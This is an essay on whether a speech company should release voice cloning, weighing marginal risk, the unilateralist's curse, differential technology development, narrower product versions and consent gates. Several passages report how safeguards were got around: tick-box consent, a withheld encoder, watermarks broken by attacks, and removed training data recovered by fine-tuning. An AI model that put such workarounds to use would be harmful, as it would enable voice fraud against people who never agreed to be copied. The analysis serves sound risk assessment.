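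*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for total misuse to stay the same when a second company lowers its safeguards to match a riskier rival's. Bad actors must know about the rival's tool, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold. They were writing about the largest general-purpose models, but the conditions apply to voice cloning too.

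They suggest that r differs between people. Suppose that professional fraudsters do 200 of the 300 units of harm, and would do 90% of it with other tools if this one didn't exist. Casual users, such as a teenager who copies a teacher's voice for a joke, do the other 100, and would do only 60% of it without this tool, since few of them would look for another. The tool therefore adds 20 units of harm from fraudsters and 40 from casual users. Overall r is still 0.8, but casual users account for two-thirds of the harm that the team could prevent. A fairly simple live check might deter most casual users, even if it only inconveniences the professionals.

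#### When everyone expects the others to go first

r also depends on what other developers decide, which may depend on what they expect our team to do. In another imaginary example, two developers have identical cloning tools that nobody else has. If only one of them releases, q is 0.2 and r is 0.3, so the release adds 80 of benefit and 210 of harm, for a net value of −130. Once one has released, q rises to 0.6 and r to 0.9 for the other, whose release then has a net value of +10.

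If each expects the other to hold back, both hold back and the result is zero. If each expects the other to release, each calculates +10 and releases, and together they produce −120. Each can then truthfully say that its own release made things slightly better than if it had held back. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of this problem, in which companies behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

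Two developers who cared only about the public could solve this by agreeing to hold back, since neither would want to break the promise. Profit makes such an agreement harder. If a release also earned its developer the equivalent of 150 units, each would want to release first, even though doing so would make the world worse.

#### Comparing oneself with competitors

This reasoning also appears in company policy. By October 2025, the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) allowed for comparisons with other developers' models, according to Williams and colleagues. These frameworks deal with much larger dangers than phone fraud, such as help with weapons. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would have to conclude that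 the reduction didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Those conditions are sensible, but Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can check them, because a competitor rarely explains all its safeguards. They also worry that small increases in risk add up. If ten companies in turn each raise the level of fraud by 5%, and each measures its effect only against the level at the time, fraud rises by 63% in total without anyone making a large change. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope, and objects to using every available model as a baseline because some widely available ones already lack adequate safeguards.

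A partial remedy is to use two baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and recommends that developers state which they mean. Our team could report both. The comparison with available models is the right one for estimating how much our own release would change the risk, but the comparison with a world without modern AI shows how much the whole industry has changed it.

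Another remedy is a fixed limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. That limit doesn't rise when another airline has more failures. The speech team has much worse data than an airline, but it could still commit to closing the feature if confirmed frauds committed with its own tool passed a set number, whatever its competitors were doing.

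#### Whether other people's conduct is an excuse

Some critics reject the argument on moral grounds. *marginal risk is bs*, a blog post, imagines a biology laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the staff's conduct would not become acceptable if they learned that another laboratory was just as careless. The post also argues that people who accept the argument give up on the cooperation that would reduce the risk.

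One commenter tried to correct the post's claim that each of a few developers must carry a large part of the total risk. In the commenter's example, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89%. With two developers it is about 86%, so the third adds less than 3 points. The example also shows that one more developer can add little to the risk even when the total risk is very high.

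Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each owner can say that the man would have become ill even without their mine, and by that reasoning nobody is responsible. Some courts would hold all the owners liable.

The two kinds of reasoning are for different questions. To estimate how many frauds its refusal would prevent, the team should use r. But if a woman asks whether the team shares the blame for the copy that fooled her mother, saying that the caller could have bought one elsewhere is a poor answer.

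### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers could each release a tool that clones a voice from a noisy phone call. Nobody has released it yet, and releasing it would do more harm than good. All ten want to do the right thing, but each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the matter and releasing it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%.

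*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In the paper's model, each of N people estimates the value of an action with some random error. If the true value is negative, each person has some probability p of making an error large enough to think it positive. The probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows.

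Things go wrong in this model because the most optimistic person decides for everybody, even though nobody is greedy and their estimates are right on average. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person to introduce the rabbits, which ruined large areas of farmland.

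Even if someone will probably release the tool whatever our team does, that may not be a good enough reason to build it, though the curse seems to support the salesperson. If the team holds back, the chance that at least one of the other nine developers releases the tool is only 61%. Even if a rival's release would replace all the misuse of the team's tool, r is then only 0.61, and with the other imaginary figures unchanged, the full version is worth about −77. If each rival had a 20% chance of releasing, r would be about 0.87, almost exactly the point at which the full version breaks even.

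Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which calls for people to be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to the group, or adjust for the unilateralist's curse on their own. Adjusting on your own works because your decision only matters when nobody else would act, and in that case you have probably overestimated the value. In one version of their model, where estimates are as noisy as the real differences between actions, two people should each act only if their estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

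If several competent competitors could release the noisy-call tool and haven't, our team should ask them why before concluding that they are timid. They may know something about fraud that the team doesn't.

However, developers read the same research and face the same pressures, so their errors aren't independent. If all ten would make the same mistake at the same time, the chance of a wrongful release is 10%, not 65%. The curse also matters most when one release is enough to cause the damage. Ordinary voice cloning was released long ago, so the argument applies more to new steps, such as cloning from much worse recordings, than to the upload button.

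The curse can also work in reverse, when any one person can block something good. If each of five reviewers has a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly using it, they will block a good feature 41% of the time. This is another reason to give only one named person the power to stop the work.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle against it. This is a serious objection to applying the principle everywhere, since plenty of good ideas began with one stubborn person. The objection is less persuasive for publishing a model's weights, because a person who turns out to be wrong can't take them back.

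*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect everyone equally. People who allow for their own fallibility become more cautious, and so avoid much of the problem. This is fair, and it agrees with the higher bar for acting in Bostrom and colleagues' model. But a company with a launch date and a sales target probably won't become more cautious unless somebody insists on it.

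### Objections to adding up at all

So far we have assumed that the team can subtract harms from benefits. Some people think that it shouldn't, or at least not always.

The people harmed never agreed to the trade. A grandmother who sends her savings to a scammer using a clone of her grandson's voice gets nothing from somebody else's audiobook. One could reply that most useful things put some risk on people who don't use them. Cars kill pedestrians, and we still allow cars. Refusing to build also hurts people who weren't asked, including patients who can no longer speak. But most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, so they get something in return for the risk, while most victims of voice fraud will never clone a voice.

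The team can partly account for this by giving extra weight to harm to outsiders. If it counts all the harm in the imaginary example twice, the full version falls from −20 to −80, and the narrower version with a strong safeguard falls from +30 to +24. The narrower version stays above zero until the weight reaches six. This won't satisfy somebody who thinks people have a right not to be copied, because the benefits to enough happy customers could still outweigh the harm at any fixed weight. But the case for the narrower version doesn't depend on counting the grandmother's losses the same as an equal loss to a customer.

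Rare but very large harms pose a different problem because their probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose someone could use a cloned voice to start a bank run, causing 100,000 units of harm. A one in a thousand chance of this adds 100 to H. A one in a hundred chance adds 1,000, and the full version falls to −220. A few years without such an attack are not enough to tell these two probabilities apart. The formal risk-benefit study of dangerous pathogen research ran into the same difficulty.

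I think it is better to do the calculation with and without the rare harm, and to prefer choices that still look acceptable with it, than to refuse any feature that might lead to a disaster. People can imagine a disaster for almost any feature, including the preset voices. The narrower version with a strong safeguard would be worth +10 even with the higher probability, if the safeguard works as well against a determined attacker as against everyone else. That is doubtful, since someone planning to start a bank run will try harder to get around it than a teenager.

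Finally, some uses may be wrong at any ratio of benefit to harm. If a nudifier mildly amused ten million people and humiliated one schoolgirl, few of us would try to calculate whether the amusement outweighed the humiliation. The definition of legitimate use helps a little here, because it excludes the amusement of people who undress strangers from B. But a tool that benefits consenting adults can still be used in ways that no amount of benefit excuses.

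The makers of general tools, such as cameras and kitchen knives, aren't to blame for every misuse, and the possibility of misuse isn't enough reason to keep such tools off the market. This defense is a bad one for a tool that does the wrong thing whenever someone uses it. The team could therefore decide in advance which outcomes it won't accept as a foreseeable, ordinary result of its product, such as sexual audio of a real person who hasn't agreed. It would drop or redesign any version that fails this test, and weigh benefits against harms only for the versions that are left.

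## Building protective technology first

In the imaginary calculation, releasing the full upload button added 40 units of benefit and 60 of harm. The harm could fall without any change to the team's product if others, such as banks and phone companies, made copied voices less useful to criminals. For example, a criminal can't use a copied voice to get into a bank account once the bank stops accepting voices as passwords. So the team might do better to wait until such protections work, or to help build them. This approach is called differential technology development. It means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that raise it, so that protection arrives first.

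### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom proposed developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because no ban is completely effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors developed as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible.

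In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that this is too dismissive of bans. He points out that the locks on his house are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divides technologies into four kinds. Most of the older examples below come from a later chapter in *Differential Technology Development* by Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2022 paper.

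| Kind of technology | What it does | Older example | In voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm, or could cause a catastrophe | Fossil fuel power | Cloning from any recording |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Capturing carbon at the power station | A watermark in every clip |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without changing the risky technology | Vaccines against engineered diseases | Detectors, and banks dropping voice passwords |
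| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | Invented voices |

The categories overlap a little. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, though they could equally be called changes to the car. But the categories are useful because they prompt a developer to look for help outside its own product. Sandbrink and colleagues think the approach can work even late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters here because anyone can already download a cloning model. In a revised summary, they describe it as one way to find options, not a substitute for wider governance.

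Protective technology sometimes follows an agreement to restrict a harmful one, even in successful cases. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2021) compared possible replacements for CFCs with similar molecules unrelated to ozone. After the agreement, patents on the replacements rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. CFC production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to the London School of Economics' page on the study.

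In that case, restricting the dangerous product led companies to develop substitutes. A developer who says "we can't restrict this until there's an alternative" may therefore have the order backwards. But an agreement among governments creates a market for substitutes, and a small speech company has little power to do the same. If it refuses to sell voice cloning, customers will mostly go to its competitors.

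### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought a version of the idea to a much wider audience. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking alone won't lead to the right one. He calls his approach d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

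Buterin's main addition to Bostrom's idea is decentralisation. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth speeding up, while Buterin wants protections that don't give more power to a central authority. A password that a family agrees on fits d/acc well. A government system that listens to everyone's phone calls for signs of fraud might catch more scammers, but it would also be very useful to a dictator.

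The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if superintelligent AI may be only a few years away, speeding up good technologies isn't enough, and governments must also slow down bad ones. In *d/acc* (2025), he replied with two proposals. The first is to make users, as well as deployers and developers, liable for the damage their AI does. The second, if liability isn't enough, is to create a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

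He also suggested making people liable if an AI hacks their equipment on the way to causing a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it. Britain does something similar for ordinary fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to repay up to £85,000 to most customers who are tricked into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. This gives banks a reason to build protections against voice cloning, no matter who made the tool.

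The idea has attracted some money. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, launched a programme for defensive technology inspired by Buterin's essay, according to 80,000 Hours. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic that the approach can do enough, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. I think this is a strong objection to relying on d/acc for humanity's survival, but it is a weak objection to using it against phone fraud, where a protection that stops half the scams is well worth having.

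In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write a concrete scenario, including which protections people could start on now. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who wants to wait for protection, including our team.

### What protects people from copied voices

A protection may be available without anyone using it. Sandberg's clearest example of differential technology development is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which researchers began designing long before anyone had a quantum computer able to break ordinary encryption. The US standards agency published the first standards for it in 2024, but in December 2026 the US government and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, were still urging everyone to switch quickly (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). So for each protection against copied voices, the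 team has to ask both how well it works and who uses it.

Banks can protect accounts from voice cloning without new technology by replacing voice passwords with, for example, a code from an app. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account using his date of birth and a clone of his voice. Yet in July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint for moving large sums. Dropping voice passwords is very effective against this kind of attack, but it doesn't protect a grandmother who is tricked by a cloned voice into sending the money herself.

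**Caller verification.** Since 2021, large US phone companies have had to attach a digital signature to calls on their internet-based networks, so that the receiving company can tell whether the caller's number is genuine. This makes it harder to fake the number of a grandson's phone. But the signature doesn't identify the speaker, so a scammer can still rent an ordinary number, claim to be the grandson, and say he has lost his phone. The British bank Monzo has an app that shows customers whether the bank is really on the line, which works well against people who impersonate Monzo. Nothing comparable is widely used for calls between relatives. A family can agree on a password, or hang up and call the grandson's usual number. Both precautions are free and work however good the copy of his voice is, but a frightened person has to remember to use them.

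**Human ears** are the default protection against voice clones, and a poor one. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners judged a clone and a genuine recording to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

A detector is a program trained on genuine and synthetic speech to tell them apart. Companies sell some detectors, and researchers give others away. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the free audio detectors scored 48% lower than on older, cleaner test sets, so their average was at most about 0.52. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic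 analysts. Both cloning and detection have changed since 2024, so the team should treat these results as a warning about old test sets, not as a measure of current detectors.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that 100 out of every million calls use a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. For every 95 clones it catches, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its warnings will be wrong, and people will soon ignore them. If it wrongly flags only one genuine call in 10,000, about half its warnings will be right. A detector is more useful where fakes are common, or where someone already has reason for suspicion, such as a bank looking into an unusual transfer.

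Google takes a different approach on some Pixel phones, where software checks calls for conversation patterns common in scams, such as urgent demands for payment. It doesn't depend on detecting whether the voice is real, so a better clone doesn't make it less effective.

A watermark is a faint pattern that a developer adds to synthetic audio. People can't hear it, but a program can detect it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to give synthetic audio a machine-readable mark. *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) tested nine watermarking methods against 22 types of attack in 109 variations. The attacks included altering the sound file, playing the sound aloud and passing it through another AI model, and no method withstood all of them.

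A watermark also appears only in speech from tools whose developers add one, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can usually delete the step that adds it, so speech without a watermark may still be synthetic. The team should probably use one anyway. If it makes the promise described in the previous section, to close the feature once confirmed frauds with its own tool pass a set number, somebody has to be able to tell which frauds used the tool. A watermark could identify some of them, if the victim or the bank recorded the call.

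Invented voices are already a nearly complete substitute in the four uses on the team's list that don't need a real person's voice, but they are almost no help to a patient who wants to sound like himself.

### Giving defenders access first

When a capability helps attackers and defenders alike, the developer can choose only who gets it first. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), the key question for AI that finds software flaws is whether defenders can deploy it before harmful uses spread.

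Anthropic tried putting protection first in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that by March the company's Claude Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a preview version only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. These defenders had a head start of about two months before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

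It is hard to know how much the head start achieved. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, so they may have gained less than the publicity suggested. But knowing which of a thousand known flaws an attacker could exploit helps defenders decide what to fix first.

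The approach makes sense for security tools because defenders can use them to find flaws and repair them. Everyone who installs a repair is then safe from that attack, and the attacker's copy of the tool becomes less useful. The defenders are also fairly easy to identify, since somebody maintains each important piece of software. Two months is still short, because many people take far longer to install an update.

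With voice cloning, there is nothing to repair. A bank could use early access to test its voice login and find that it should switch the login off, and a detector company could use it to generate samples. Both uses are worthwhile, but they could be finished in a few weeks. After that, access to cloning doesn't help anyone protect a grandmother from a caller imitating her grandson. Letting speech clinics use cloning first may also be a good idea because of its benefits, but it doesn't make the later public release any safer.

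### Telling protection from harm

Nielsen's main objection is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. Critics of the American "Star Wars" programme argued that a shield against nuclear missiles, though it looks purely defensive, would make the country behind it more tempted to strike first. Bostrom has used some forms of geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) as an example of a dangerous technology, while other people see geoengineering as protection against global warming.

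Experts can also miss the danger altogether. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop the stealth bomber.

Research on catching impostors has helped make voice cloning possible. The speaker encoder that lets Google's 2018 system imitate a voice came from work on speaker verification, which checks whether people are who they say they are. Public detectors could similarly help forgers, who can generate many clips and use one that passes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI can also speed up attacks, sometimes in unpredictable ways.

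This is a serious problem for anyone deciding what to fund for the next thirty years, but less so for a team deciding whether to build one feature. Sandberg thinks people can foresee harm more easily when it comes from a technology's defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Voice cloning's defining feature is copying a particular person's voice, so the danger is easy to foresee. Some protections also give attackers no help, such as a bank no longer accepting voices as passwords. The team can prefer protections like these and be more careful with detectors, for instance by giving them to banks and phone companies instead of putting them on a public website.

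### Getting others to wait

Whether a delay works also depends on other developers. *Thinking Out Loud* quotes a passage in which Sandbrink and colleagues admit that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one developer, or a handful who coordinate, leads the field. Sandberg's survey of past bans similarly suggests that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides. Voice cloning runs on a phone, many people want it, and developers in many countries offer it, so our team's delay will do little to slow it elsewhere.

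Speeding up protection is easier because it doesn't require everyone to agree. Sandberg notes that the unilateralist's curse, under which the most optimistic developer decides for everybody, becomes a blessing when the action is good, because one willing funder is enough. Our team could give labelled samples of its synthetic speech to detector companies next week, without asking any competitor. If r, the share of the harm that would happen anyway, is as high as the salesperson thinks, this might prevent more fraud than withholding the upload button, because a detector trained on samples from many systems also works on clones made with other companies' tools.

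### "We need to build it to defend against it"

A developer can use differential technology development to justify almost anything by calling it defensive. Bostrom's own paper recommended getting superintelligent AI early, partly because it would help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that this isn't obvious at all, since superintelligence might help attackers more. He also suspects that what people count as protective depends on which danger they are discussing. In 2002 they worried more about nanotechnology, and by 2024 more about AI.

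The same argument recurred in the autumn of 2026, over whether AI companies that worry about catastrophe should stop on their own. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposed this. He would prefer a global pause, but thinks that if the race continues anyway, the safety-minded companies should get as far ahead as possible and then spend their lead on safety research. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that the plan amounts to openly racing to dominate, on the reasoning that powerful AI is dangerous and so the good guys must build it first. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin would rather spread defensive capacity widely and fears that the plan would breed mistrust even among safety-minded laboratories.

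Alexander makes a good point about what happens when only the careful people stop, which is the marginal harm argument again. But every competitor can believe it is one of the careful ones. His plan depends on a company slowing down when it has the most to gain by continuing, so outsiders would want to know in advance what would make it slow down.

The argument is much easier to judge for a single feature, because the team can ask what the defence requires. A company building a detector for cloned speech needs samples of it. The company can make them with models that anyone can download, or the team can make some in its own office with volunteers. Neither method requires letting the public upload recordings to clone. A leaflet would also be a cheaper way to protect people by raising awareness of cloning than releasing the feature.

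### A test for a delay

Waiting for protection makes sense mainly when a release would do more harm than good today but more good than harm once the protection exists. If the imaginary figures are yearly amounts, the full upload button is worth −20 a year. If new protections arrive in a year and halve the harm it adds, it will then be worth +10 a year. Over five years, releasing it today is worth −20 + 4 × 10 = +20, while releasing it after the wait is worth 4 × 10 = +40, so the team should wait.

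If r is 0.9, however, the button is already worth +10 a year, and +25 with the protections. Releasing it today is worth +110 over five years, and waiting for the protections lowers that to +100. The narrower version with a strong safeguard is worth +30 a year from the start, so waiting for detectors is a poor reason to hold it back.

Two complications favour a limit that starts low and changes as the evidence comes in, such as a few clinics this year and more the next. First, a technology's harms may become harder to reduce as its use grows, a possibility that *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes in its mathematical model of the decision. A large release would then slow the protection that people are waiting for. Second, people learn about the risks as time passes, even if nobody builds anything in the meantime.

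Because a team can easily announce a delay and then forget why, it should write down which protection it is waiting for, who is building it, and what date or result will end the wait.

| The team is waiting until... | Who is building it | What ends the wait | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five banks that our users mention most stop accepting voices as passwords | The banks | All five confirm it in writing, or 1 September 2027 | Yes |
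| Detectors work on phone calls | Two detector companies, using our samples | They catch 95% of our clones and wrongly flag at most one genuine call in 10,000, or 1 December 2027 | Yes |
| Our clips carry a watermark that survives a phone call | The team | The watermark survives in 99 of 100 test calls, or 1 March 2027 | Yes, but only our own engineers are holding things up |
| Society has adapted | Nobody in particular | Nothing | No |

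OpenAI's 2024 preview of its Voice Engine would pass only part of this test. The company named a protection that banks had to provide, which was to stop using voice passwords. But it promised only to make a better-informed decision later, so outsiders couldn't tell when the wait was over.

If two of the banks still accept voices on 1 September, the person with the power to stop the work should decide again, in writing, whether to release, release something narrower, or refuse. If the team extends the wait automatically, it has refused without admitting it. A patient who is losing his speech and hears "not yet" may wait instead of recording his voice with another company while he still can.

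## Building a narrower version

Banks and phone companies may take years to make copied voices less useful to criminals, but the speech team can change its own product much sooner. In the imaginary calculation, the full upload button was worth −20, while a narrower version that kept 90% of the benefit and 10% of the harm was worth +30. The team won't know these percentages for a real safeguard. Every safeguard makes the product worse for some honest users, and people find ways around all of them. Publishing the weights also removes any check that runs on the team's servers, but it doesn't add abilities the model never learned.

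### Leaving material out of training

A developer can weaken a harmful ability by removing examples of it from the training data, because a model is usually bad at things it has never seen. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners did this with Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025. They trained it on genomes from every branch of life but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, so that it would be harder to design a dangerous virus with the model. They kept the viruses that infect bacteria, which doctors hope to use against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. When the researchers tested the model on proteins from human viruses, it predicted the effects of mutations about as badly as guessing.

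This makes Evo 2 less useful to people who study human viruses for good reasons. A vaccine researcher who wants to know which mutations a virus could survive gets no more help from it than an attacker does.

Someone who has the weights can also train the model on the data that was left out. When other researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it recovered part of the missing ability. Text models were more resistant in a 2025 experiment by the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers removed documents related to biological threats before training, and the models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such documents. But they could still use this information when someone put it in the prompt.

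Filters remove harmless material too. Stability AI filtered out sexual images before training Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator it released in November 2022. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. The company loosened the filter for the next version, released about two weeks later.

This approach suits voice cloning less well, because a model learns to clone from recordings of many different speakers, not from any particular kind of recording. If the team trained its system on only its twenty actors, the system would probably copy strangers badly, but its training would also cover fewer accents and ways of speaking. Outsiders could still add cloning to the published weights, much as researchers modified a video model by adding one small layer.

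### Offering only preset voices

The team can instead leave out voice cloning and offer only the twenty voices it recorded. Users then can't copy a particular grandson's voice, but they also can't use the tool for eight of the twelve uses on the team's list.

Offering only preset voices doesn't stop fraud that works without imitating a specific person. Someone pretending to be from the tax office, for example, only has to sound confident, because the victim doesn't expect to recognize the voice.

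A preset voice can also copy someone who never agreed to it. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for US regulators, says that the company Speechify offered a voice called "Mr. President" and promoted it on its blog as a "Barack Obama voice simulator". The federation found no sign that Obama had licensed his voice. Our team should therefore keep a signed agreement for every voice it offers.

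### Withholding the encoder

A developer can also train a voice-cloning model and publish it without the part that takes in new voices, as Mistral did with Voxtral TTS and Kyutai did with its 2025 model.

In the full version of *Voxtral TTS*, an encoder takes a recording of 3 to 30 seconds and divides each second into 12.5 slices. It describes each slice with 37 codes, one for the content of the speech and 36 for its sound. The main model takes these codes, followed by the text, and produces codes for new speech in the same voice, which a decoder turns into sound. The download omits the encoder but still works with its 20 preset voices, because the encoder is needed only for new recordings.

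Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), the launch announcement, gives no safety reason for withholding the encoder. It promotes the paid service, which cost $0.016 per 1,000 characters, partly on its ability to create custom voices from three seconds of audio. The model also performed best at cloning. In blind comparisons with a fast model from ElevenLabs, listeners preferred Voxtral 58.3% of the time with preset voices and 68.4% with cloned ones. Withholding the encoder makes cloning harder whatever Mistral's motive, but a company that withholds a component to protect sales may release it when its sales strategy changes.

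This restriction also limited some honest users. An author who wanted to narrate a book in her own voice had to send recordings to Mistral and pay for each use. Users also lost some control over emotion. The model doesn't take written instructions such as "sound angry", and in its own tests Mistral changed the emotion by supplying a different recording of the same speaker in the right mood. Without the encoder, users can't do this with a new recording, even one from an actor who has consented.

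The download was also for non-commercial use only. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* contrasts this with the freer licence on earlier Voxtral models. But the model inherited the restriction from the licence on the datasets of recordings behind its preset voices. The files' Hugging Face page still showed 86,736 downloads in one month.

The published model still contains most of what it needs to copy a voice, and outsiders have since reported a way around the missing encoder. Mistral's paid service also accepts a one-off recording, so anyone who can't clone a voice with the free files can use the service instead. Whether they can copy a stranger's voice there depends on what the service checks.

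Mistral restricted the next generation further. It launched Voxtral 3 on 20 October 2026, and none of the four models can be downloaded, according to Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026). According to Mistral's *Voxtral 3*, the company offers them through its service or for customers to run themselves. This gives Mistral more control over who uses them, but hobbyists who want only the preset voices get no free version of the new models.

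### Checking that the speaker agrees

A voice-cloning service can ask whether the speaker has agreed, but many accept the user's answer without checking it. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, published a test of six services: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify.

The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, they noted what each company asked them for, what it charged and whether it used any technical means to check that the speaker had consented. They also read the privacy policies and asked the companies how they used customers' recordings and prevented unauthorised copies.

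ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only required users to tick a box or make a similar promise that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript required a recorded consent statement, as IT Brew (2025) reported, and Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, according to NBC Miami. The researchers considered these two checks better, but found that people could get around both. Most of the companies asked only for a name and an email address.

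ElevenLabs replied that it already used several safeguards, including customer screening and a voice check, according to Biometric Update. Yet the researchers only had to tick a box to copy a voice. The voice check may apply to only some of the company's products, so a buyer should ask which products each safeguard covers. The test included only six companies, and not all of them answered the questions. The test shows how easily an ordinary customer could copy someone's voice in early 2025, but it didn't measure how often customers did so.

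Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* describes a separate test with similar results. Descript and another service, Veed, transcribed the user's speech and checked it against a set script, but the testers found the few technical hurdles fairly easy to get past.

#### A consent gate

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) demonstrates a stronger design called a voice consent gate. A language model writes two new sentences for each speaker. One states that the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the model. The other is about an everyday topic, such as the weather, and adds a wider range of sounds. The speaker reads both into a microphone, and a speech recognition system checks whether the words match the text. If they do, the cloning model copies the voice from that same recording.

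The sentences are new each time, so a clip from social media won't contain them. The system clones the recording in which the speaker agrees, so it doesn't need to check separately that the right person agreed. The speaker also learns from the sentences what is going on, which they wouldn't from a request to "say something for my ringtone."

Hugging Face acknowledges that someone could generate the required sentences with another speech tool. But a person who can imitate the victim well enough to pass the gate has less need of the team's tool, so this weakness may add little harm. It matters more if the other tool's copy is good enough to pass the gate but not to fool someone who knows the victim well.

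The gate's code is public and easy to modify, so someone running it at home can remove the check. The gate also can't limit what the clone says afterwards. A woman who agrees to narrate one audiobook hasn't agreed to voice a political advertisement, so the team would need to record what each speaker agreed to and let speakers withdraw their consent.

#### From a typed promise to a recorded phrase

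By July 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America published its draft complaint, Speechify's Studio product was showing users a script to read aloud, but it accepted speech that didn't match the script. The testers cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure, and a voice they cloned in the paid product also worked in Speechify's free one.

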